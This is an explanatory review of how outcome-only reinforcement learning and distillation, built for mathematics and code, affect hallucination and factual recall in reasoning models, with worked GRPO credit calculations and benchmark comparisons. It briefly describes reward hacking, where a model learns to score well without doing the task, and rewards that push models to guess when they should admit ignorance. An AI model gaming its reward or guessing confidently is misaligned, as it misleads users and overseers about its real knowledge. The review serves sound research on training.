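# How training methods built for mathematics and code affect the factual reliability of language models

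## How reasoning models are trained and what a factual question asks of them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. Developers worked out the training method on mathematics and programming, where it produced large gains, and they now apply it to questions that require recalling a fact, such as a date or a name. Researchers disagree about the effect. Some experiments suggest that models absorb false statements from their own traces and learn to guess when they should admit ignorance. In others, the same kind of training improved factual recall.

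### The training recipe

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning models, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training supplies most of the facts that a model can later state without looking them up. Researchers call the facts stored in a model's weights its parametric knowledge. All later training is called post-training.

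The best-known published account of post-training for reasoning is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model produced 16 rollouts, which are complete attempts with a reasoning trace and a final answer. A program scored each rollout on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then made the rollouts that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and a reward that depends on the final answer and not on the trace is called an outcome-only reward.

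R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps without having been given examples of this, often writing "wait" when it did so.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added a cold start, a round of fine-tuning on example traces before reinforcement learning. They sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. This filter also did not check the individual statements in each trace. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the output. The team preferred traces in which the model first worked out what the problem meant and then reasoned with "reflection and verification",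 so the model had already been trained to reconsider its reasoning when reinforcement learning started.

Reinforcement learning came next, then another round of fine-tuning that mixed reasoning with ordinary tasks such as writing, then a final stage of reinforcement learning on a broader set of prompts. Two of the rewards in this longer pipeline did depend on the trace. One measured the share of its words in the target language, and the other came from a safety model that evaluated the entire response. Neither tested whether statements in the trace were true. For helpfulness, the team scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

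Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has been the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates this full pipeline from two shorter ones. One skips the initial fine-tuning, or "cold start", and uses only reinforcement learning, as in R1-Zero. The other, distillation, uses only fine-tuning, on traces from a stronger model.

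The cold start has also grown. DeepSeek used thousands of examples. For the larger of two reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used about 2.25 million, with traces taken largely from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on another developer's traces can pass on habits such as backtracking, in which a model proposes a step or claim and then withdraws it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is an exception, because the team began reinforcement learning on a model with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Microsoft's product page, *MAI Thinking 1*, lists fine-tuning on model-generated completions as part of post-training. This is compatible with the technical report's use of self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs.

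### Why mathematics and code came first

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of outputs. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, or more than five million rollouts in total, which is too many for people to grade. A program, however, can compare a number with a reference answer or run code against a set of tests. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training data because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. They also chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having found that a model trained with one learns to score well without doing the task well, a failure known as reward hacking.

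Factual answers are a little harder to check with a program, because one thing can have several names. Yao and colleagues give the example of a quiz question about which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two. The reference answer is "Abode of Peace", an alias of Brunei, so a program that compares strings marks "Brunei" wrong. Developers avoid this problem by offering multiple-choice options or by using a second language model to check whether two answers match.

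The other advantage of mathematics and code is that a model can find its mistakes by redoing the work. Suppose a model must multiply 17 by 24. It splits 24 into 20 and 4, gets 340 for the first product, but writes 58 instead of 68 for the second, for a total of 398. If it then adds 10 times 24 to 7 times 24, it gets 240 plus 168, which is 408. The two results disagree, so at least one is wrong, and a third attempt can find the error. The question and the rules of arithmetic contain everything needed for the correction, so a wrong step does little harm beyond making the text longer.

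### Deriving an answer and recalling one

A closed-book question is one that the model must answer without documents or search, such as what year the pianist Clara Schumann died. She died in 1896. If the model writes 1886 in its reasoning trace, it cannot find the mistake by working from the words of the question. It may go on to write "wait, it was 1896", but this date comes from the same weights as the first, and neither the question nor the trace contains evidence for either date.

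Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate the contrast with another pair of examples. A model that miscounts the letter r in "raspberry" can reread the word, so the mistake is part of a search that ends in the solution. A model that answers a question about Mount Everest may write that the mountain is in Arizona, then retract this and give the right answer. Because the question needed no search, the model has added a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, to a task that didn't require it.

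The two kinds of task overlap. A model that can recall that Robert Schumann died in 1856 and that his widow outlived him by about forty years can add the two to check the date it gives for her death. Many exam questions in chemistry or biology combine a remembered fact with a calculation or an inference. Reasoning traces can help with such questions, and the benefit may come from either the inference or the recall of related facts.

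How much a trace can help also depends on whether the model has stored the fact and how reliably it can retrieve it. The model may never have stored the fact, because it was absent from the training text or appeared too rarely. A longer trace then produces the right answer only by luck, and the honest response is abstention, declining to answer. The model may instead have stored the fact but retrieve it only in some attempts. A trace might help here by bringing up information associated with the fact, and reinforcement learning might help by making successful attempts more common. If the model retrieves the fact easily, a long trace only adds chances for error. A single wrong answer does not show whether the fact was missing or the retrieval failed, which is one reason experiments on different questions can give conflicting results.

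### Knowledge questions in reinforcement learning

Developers' technical reports show that they also use reinforcement learning outside mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 on 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 algorithm problems, but also on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry and almost a third in biology. The reward was 1 if the model chose the right option and 0 otherwise. Another 66,000 general prompts included factual questions, for which a learned reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary.

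The proportions are larger in NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The team used about 121,000 competition mathematics tasks, 22,000 coding tasks and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and engineering, generated from reference documents. These counts do not show each subject's weight in training, because the team fixed the ratio of subjects in every batch. The team also published related multiple-choice and open-ended question sets under the name "knowledge". The accompanying training environments check the chosen option or have a language model judge whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. In a later stage that used human preferences, the reward model judged only the final answer. The traces grew longer as a result, so the team added a reward that depended on the trace's length but not its accuracy, favoring shorter traces.

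Knowledge questions make up a smaller share of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts. Ettinger and colleagues drew 7,129 of roughly 105,000 prompts, about 7%, from a collection of college-level exam questions with reference answers by subject experts. For prompts with such reference answers, a language model compares the response with the reference and scores it from 0 to 1. The reward includes no separate check on the statements in the reasoning trace.

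MAI-Thinking-1 is weaker evidence on this point. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, which it then combined. One was for reasoning in science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Factual recall was not a target, though the team tested the finished model on knowledge.

The reports support the claim that developers train models on knowledge-heavy questions with rewards for the final answer, but the extent of this practice is uncertain. Most of these questions are scientific, and multiple-choice science questions often require some derivation. The reports therefore give much less support to the claim that developers train at scale on pure recall, where the case for harm is clearest.

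DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a blind guess is right between one time in eight and one time in four. If a model makes 16 independent guesses at a question, the chance that at least one is right is about 99% with four options and 88% with eight. A question can therefore produce a rewarded rollout even when the model never stored the answer.

Developers also select training questions by difficulty. NVIDIA's team dropped questions the model already answered correctly every time, and moved towards harder ones as training went on. For the smaller Olmo model, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts it solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. This selection focuses mathematics training on problems the model can nearly solve, but with factual questions it shifts training away from facts the model recalls readily and towards those it retrieves unreliably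 or does not have.

### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions recur in the research on factual reliability:

- TriviaQA (2017) is a large collection of quiz questions, originally supplied with documents that contain the answers. Researchers turn it into a closed-book test by leaving the documents out. Most current models have probably met the relevant facts in pre-training.
- Natural Questions (2019) consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. It too serves as a closed-book test when the model sees only the question.
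- SimpleQA (2024) is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. Its makers selected them to be difficult for GPT-4, so scores run far lower than on TriviaQA.
- SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a subset of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that researchers at Google cleaned up, correcting wrong labels and removing near-duplicates.
- QuALITY (2022) asks about the contents of particular articles and stories. Atmakuru and Goyal use it for facts that a model has not met before: they first train the model on the texts, then on the questions, and then withhold the texts.

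Developers have reported conflicting results on such tests. During the training of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on SimpleQA was 17.8% after the cold start, 28.2% after the first stage of reinforcement learning, 24.9% after the second round of fine-tuning and 30.1% at the end, so recall improved during both stages of reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model got worse on PopQA, another set of short factual questions. It scored 37.0% just before reinforcement learning, 31.9% after it and 30.9% after a longer run, while its mathematics scores rose. That fall is far larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about 0.16 points. The two models differ in size, training data and benchmark, so the comparison cannot show why the results differ, but it does show that reinforcement learning does not always improve recall or always harm it.

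### The argument for harm

Atmakuru and Goyal supply the fullest version of the case that the recipe does damage when developers carry it over to factual questions. With the older worry about guessing included, the argument has six premises:

1. An outcome-only reward credits the whole trace. When the final answer is right, training reinforces the false statements that came before it along with the true ones.
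2. Traces on factual questions contain falsehoods, even when they lead to a correct answer.
3. Backtracking does not neutralise them. A retracted false statement is still part of the text that training makes more probable, and the retraction does not cancel the effect.
4. Training on such traces makes the model more likely to repeat the same falsehoods later, in response to other questions.
5. The reward also discourages abstention. "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess is sometimes right.
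6. Users therefore get less reliable answers. This step needs more than the other five, because the same training may improve recall by more than it adds in errors and guesses.

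## What a reward for the final answer reinforces

GRPO rewards the whole response when the final answer is correct, so it can reinforce false statements in the reasoning. But it also penalizes responses with wrong answers, and these may contain the same false statements, which could offset some of that reinforcement.

### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning. The algorithm converts each rollout's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary:

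advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in the middle of the trace gets the same advantage as the final answer. Training makes each token more probable in the context where the model wrote it if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training changes these probabilities.

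Suppose a model answers the question "When did Clara Schumann die?" eight times, with a reward of 1 for "1896" and 0 for anything else. If only one answer is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. If six answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

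When a share p of the rollouts is correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a correct rollout is therefore (1 − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to √((1 − p)/p). For a wrong rollout it is −√(p/(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025) derives both expressions in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and points out that GRPO reinforces a success more strongly than it penalizes a failure on questions the model usually fails, and does the reverse on questions the model usually gets right.

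| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Each correct rollout gets the most credit when it is the only one in its group, but the group's total positive credit is largest when half the rollouts are correct. That total is the group size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of rollouts that are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, likewise prove that the strength of the update to the model's weights on a question is exactly proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, for groups of any size. A group whose answers are all correct or all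 incorrect therefore does not change the weights. Using the recorded success rates of about 215,000 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

For a false statement in a single trace, the credit per rollout matters more than the sum. The statement gets about 4.6 times as much credit if its rollout is the only correct one of eight as it would if six were correct. On a multiple-choice question about a fact the model never stored, that one correct rollout is a lucky guess, and the model may have invented all the support for its answer in the trace. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this as a reason why models in their experiments retained false statements from hard questions more strongly than those from easy ones.

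Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division weights questions unequally according to their difficulty, and introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. Bay and Yearick calculate that the very easy and very hard problems in their mathematics set supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. Ettinger and colleagues also left it out when they trained Olmo 3, and they discarded unanimous groups. Without the division, the advantage of a correct rollout is 1 − p, which is 0.875 when one rollout of eight is correct and 0.25 when six are. A correct rollout on the harder question then gets 3.5 times as much credit as one on the easier question, compared with 4.6 times when the division is kept.

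### When a false statement gets no net credit

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 each and the six wrong ones have −0.58 each, so the totals are 3.46 and −3.46. This has a consequence for false statements, which is derived here from the formula and is not a finding of the cited papers.

Suppose the same false statement appears in one of the two correct rollouts and in three of the six wrong ones. It gets 1.73 from the correct rollout and −0.58 from each of the three wrong ones, and these cancel exactly before rounding. Training makes the statement more probable if it appears only in one correct rollout, and less probable if it appears only in wrong ones.

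In general, let a be the share of correct rollouts that contain the statement and b the share of wrong rollouts that do. Its net credit is then:

group size × √(p(1 − p)) × (a − b)

In the example, a and b are both one half. The sign depends only on whether the statement is more common in correct rollouts or in wrong ones, so a false statement that appears in half of each is neither reinforced nor discouraged. The first premise therefore needs a qualification, because GRPO reinforces a false statement only if it is more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones.

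On recall questions, false details about the right answer can appear mostly in correct rollouts, because a rollout that reaches the right answer usually discusses the right subject. If the question asks for the world's highest mountain, the correct rollouts discuss Everest and may give it the wrong height or put it in the wrong country, while a rollout that settles on K2 may not mention Everest. GRPO will then reinforce the false details about Everest. However, training on balance makes a false candidate answer less probable, because "The highest mountain is K2" appears in every rollout that ends with K2, but in correct rollouts only when the model considers and rejects it.

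Chance matters too. If a false statement appears in only one rollout of eight, its credit depends entirely on whether that rollout's final answer was correct. The average effect over many such statements may be close to zero, but training still reinforces some and suppresses others.

For each training question, Atmakuru and Goyal picked a correct rollout at random and extracted a false statement from it, which selects for statements with positive credit. They compared these with false statements about questions the model did not train on. Their main analysis does not count how often the same statements appeared in wrong rollouts, or follow statements that appeared only in wrong rollouts. The rise in recall they report is therefore evidence that the cancellation is incomplete for the statements they selected, but it does not show that the model absorbed more falsehoods overall.

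The cancellation is also only approximate, partly because the same sentence follows different text in different traces. Training changes a sentence's probability given the text before it, so the pushes may not fully offset each other. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that the offset is exact when several rollouts open with identical text. Each token of the shared opening in effect gets credit according to the mean reward of all the rollouts that begin that way. For example, if two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25. If one correct and three wrong rollouts share an opening, their mean is also 0.25, so the opening gets no credit. The opening can even lose probability in a rollout that ends with the right answer, if most of the others that began the same way failed.

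Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. But the proof covers only text that is identical from the first token on, so it is unlikely to apply to a false statement deep in a long trace. The proof also assumes a single update per batch and a loss that gives every token in the group equal weight.

The original version of GRPO doesn't meet the last assumption, because it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this gives each token in a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. Suppose that in the example above the correct rollout has 500 tokens and the three wrong ones have 1,500 each. The penalty for the false statement then offsets only a third of the credit, so training reinforces the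 statement. Without the division by length, the credit and penalty would have cancelled out. If the wrong rollouts are shorter than the correct one, the penalty exceeds the credit and training discourages the statement. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this bias by weighting all tokens equally.

Fine-tuning has no wrong rollouts to provide an offset. *DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with a simpler method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, which discards the model's incorrect solutions and trains on the correct ones with equal weight. DeepSeek's cold start for R1 also kept only traces with a correct final answer. This training moves the model towards writing whatever the kept traces contain, about as often as they contain it. The filter removes false statements only to the extent that they lead to wrong answers, so the first premise applies more directly to the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning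 than to GRPO.

### Why the problem is smaller in mathematics

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the published argument closest to the cancellation argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They classify whole traces as correct or incorrect and assume that correct traces lead to the right answer more often than incorrect ones. They then prove that, in a large enough group, correct traces have a positive average advantage and incorrect traces a negative one. GRPO would then favor sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

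The size of this effect depends on how much more often correct traces reach the right answer than incorrect ones do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the traces are correct and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time. If incorrect traces do so 20% of the time, the formula of Wen and colleagues gives correct traces an average advantage of about 0.70 and incorrect ones −0.70. If incorrect traces do so 85% of the time, the averages shrink to about 0.08 and −0.08. The first case is like mathematics and the second like simple recall.

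In mathematics, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a multiplication error usually leads to a reward of 0 unless the model corrects it or makes a second error that cancels it. But a model asked to name the highest mountain can be wrong about where Everest is and still answer correctly. Guessing is also less useful in mathematics, because the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, whereas a multiple-choice science question may have only four options. Some factual questions also require steps that depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake makes the final answer wrong. For those questions, the reward works more as it does in mathematics.

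Faulty steps in mathematics are also easier to find than false factual statements, because redoing the calculation is enough. To check factual statements, Atmakuru and Goyal had a language model compare them with the source story or with pages retrieved from the web.

Still, right answers with bad reasoning are common in mathematics. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a 32-billion-parameter model examine correct solutions by three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them, typically guessing the answer or skipping steps. When they trained one of the three further with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%. Treating flawed solutions as wrong during training slowed early progress but led to higher scores on the 2024 AIME. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also object that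 rewarding only the outcome gives full credit to faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by accident.

Wen and colleagues saw a better trend when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The share of its correct answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial share of those responses still had flaws. The two teams used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Ding and colleagues found that many judge models flag trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified, so such estimates depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their main assumption can fail. GRPO may reinforce a bias from pre-training that happens to lead to right answers.

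There is less evidence from outside mathematics. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a training run on questions that combine images and text. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, while the reasoning became less reliable. These questions require interpreting a picture, so the result is a poor guide to factual recall.

In a study of recall, Atmakuru and Goyal found false statements in 25–55% of the sentences in reasoning traces, depending on the model and the questions. The 20–40% reported by Ding and colleagues isn't comparable because it counts whole solutions. If even one sentence in four is false, nearly every long trace would contain a falsehood, including traces that lead to correct answers. The mathematics results therefore don't show that recall is safe. The theorem of Wen and colleagues offers little help with recall either, because GRPO has hardly any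 correct traces to reinforce if almost all of them count as incorrect.

### Li and Ng's theoretical account

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) offer a different explanation of the harm, arguing that training on the final answer alone has three general properties that lead to hallucination, regardless of which statements receive credit. They assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They also analyze a simpler algorithm than GRPO that scales each update by the reward, without first subtracting the average reward. A wrong answer therefore has no effect on the model, whereas in GRPO it has a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group is correct.

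The first property is a noisy training signal. If the model rarely answers correctly, most attempts produce no update and an occasional success produces a large one. As the chance of a correct answer, p, falls, the noise grows relative to the average update. The ratio of the update's standard deviation to its mean is about 1 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when one in a hundred is. Li and Ng state this relative growth in their proof, but they also describe the variance itself as extremely high when p is small. By their own calculation the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero along with p. The relative noise makes learning from hard questions unstable, but it does not by itself favor false statements over true ones.

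Their second argument concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs. A model has to keep trying varied outputs to find correct answers it does not yet give, and Li and Ng argue that this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof requires every unexplored output to keep at least some minimum probability. Li and Ng add this minimum as a condition for continued learning; the reward does not impose it. In practice, researchers often have the opposite problem, called entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs become too similar during training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* covers a variant of GRPO designed to reduce it.

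The third property is the existence of spurious local optima, states where training stops although the model is still wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time never receives a reward, so it gets no signal to change. The same happens in GRPO when all the rollouts in a group are wrong. This is the most convincing of the three arguments. It explains why a confident error survives training, but not why a model would make more errors after training than before.

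None of the three arguments is specific to factual content. The theorems depend on a binary reward and on the chance of a correct answer, and they apply equally to arithmetic, where the same kind of training produces large gains. Something else must explain the difference between mathematics and recall. The third argument may apply more strongly to recall, because a model cannot work out a fact it never stored, but this goes beyond Li and Ng's theorem, which applies to all kinds of question alike. Li and Ng also propose a training method that rewards factual statements in the trace as well as the final answer.

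### Li and Ng's comparison of twelve models

Li and Ng also compared six reasoning models with six counterparts that had not gone through large-scale reasoning training, and report that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three benchmarks used. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. For both, a language model judged whether each answer was truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the tested model must choose the factual one.

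They give exact scores for both models in three of the six pairs. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which were not among the twelve. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

| Model without reasoning training → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
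| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The comparison is weak evidence about outcome-only rewards. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled from R1 and did not undergo reinforcement learning themselves. The two largest drops in the table come from this group. They may show that fine-tuning a small model on another model's reasoning harms its factual reliability, but that training did not itself use GRPO. The pairs also differ in other ways. DeepSeek built the two smallest distilled Qwen models on versions of Qwen specialized for mathematics, but Li and Ng compared them with general-purpose versions.

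Some of the HaluEval-QA scores are also implausible as measures of knowledge. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. If that score reflected the model's real choices, always picking the answer it rejected would score 88.4%. Unfinished responses or answers in the wrong format are a more likely cause. Several of the ordinary models also scored below 50%, so the problem affects both groups in the comparison.

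DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the more informative pair, because R1 did go through large-scale reinforcement learning and scored lower than V3 on all three benchmarks. Li and Ng took 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and checked R1's traces by hand. R1's errors came most often from mistakes in its reasoning, and next most often from giving a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. A reward for the final answer should discourage the second kind of error. Li and Ng selected only questions on which R1 did worse, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often R1's reasoning prevented an error. R1's fine-tuning also differed from V3's, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

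The OpenAI models show the opposite result, and o1 scores higher than GPT-4o on every benchmark. OpenAI has not published its training methods in enough detail to explain the difference. But it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the scores are hard to reconcile with the view that such training generally increases hallucination.

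## What backtracking can correct when the task is recall

A model has to detect a mistake before it can backtrack and correct it. In mathematics it can check an answer by redoing the work, but on a factual question it often has only its own memory to check against.

### Four behaviors and where models get them

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, describe four behaviors that expert human problem solvers share with successful reasoning models:

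- Verification is checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach after finding an error in it.
- Subgoal setting is splitting a problem into manageable steps.
- Backward chaining is working from the desired result back to the starting point.

They studied these behaviors with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and the similar-sized Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen already verified and backtracked before this training, while Llama rarely did. When they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been prompted to show these behaviors, Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning.

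Gandhi and colleagues found that example traces ending in a wrong solution prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as traces ending in a right one, while placeholder text of the same length did not help. In Countdown, the later reward for correct answers corrects bad arithmetic, so wrong examples do little harm. False statements in example traces about facts may be harder to correct this way, because the final answer often does not depend on them. The study did not test factual questions.

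Developers can teach a model to reflect and verify in a cold start, as DeepSeek did by choosing traces that contained both. Distillation passes on the teacher's behavior, including a lack of reflection. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Every trace from the original model contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The researchers fine-tuned it on traces from Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained such a phrase. Afterwards, 13% of the fine-tuned model's traces contained one.

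Prompting a model to consider alternatives can also prolong its thinking without any training. So can budget forcing, in which a program appends the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its trace. When Aneesh and colleagues prompted their model to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases about 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

The survey by Hu and colleagues cites evidence that harder problems, with more paths to search, need more backtracking in the fine-tuning data. A question about one stored fact has few paths to search, so this finding gives little reason to train models to backtrack on such questions.

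### Real revision and the word "wait"

A model can write "wait" without revising anything. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the correct answer through a trace and looks for the point where that probability jumps. Before the jump, a model that writes "wait" is typically reconsidering its current path, while after the jump it is usually rechecking an answer it has already reached.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label more than a million of their traces for changes of strategy. Only about 6.3% contained a real change, and those traces tended to be less accurate than the rest. The changes may not have caused the errors, since a model may change strategy more often on problems it finds hard. The team also showed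 the models their first attempt and told them to reconsider it. When the model had been uncertain, this raised accuracy by 8.41 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by less on the other two tasks. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

More recent models also revise less than their wording suggests. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters or characters stand for a word or phrase. A moment of apparent reconsideration counted as substantive only if the model changed its reasoning and based the change on a clue. Between 14.7% and 67.2% of such moments qualified, depending on the model. The models corrected 3–23% of their wrong first answers and replaced 0–11% of their right ones with wrong answers. Every model's accuracy rose, by between 0.6 and 11.4 percentage points.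 These gains were modest even though a rebus supplies clues against which a model can check each candidate answer.

Models do much better with errors that someone else has put into their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine models, cut them off at five points and inserted material such as a faulty step or a false mathematical rule. When the models continued from there, they usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt helped, and accuracy fell when paraphrasing removed them from the traces. All the problems were in mathematics, science or logic, and every model had already solved them once.

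These results are compatible with the low correction rates on rebus puzzles. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which models fixed errors supplied from outside but missed the same errors in their own output. An inserted error conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, but a false memory comes from the same weights that have to detect it.

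### What reflection adds in mathematics

The most detailed measurements of reflection come from mathematics. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of competition problems. A language model marked each candidate answer in the rollouts, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The team defined reflection as everything after the first candidate answer, and compared each candidate with the next.

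More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether models can learn to correct themselves from examples. They found about 6,000 problems with two kinds of trace, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They built five training sets from these problems, with different shares of corrective traces, and fine-tuned two models on each set.

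| Share of corrective traces | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: chance of fixing a wrong answer | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: chance of fixing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Corrective examples did not consistently change accuracy or the chance that a right candidate would immediately follow a wrong one. Training on traces with more reflection of any kind did help. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on the same number of tokens from traces with one. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points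 and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 and 0.1.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces help because they show several ways to solve the same problem. If so, the benefit may not carry over to recall, because there aren't several ways to work out a fact such as when Clara Schumann died.

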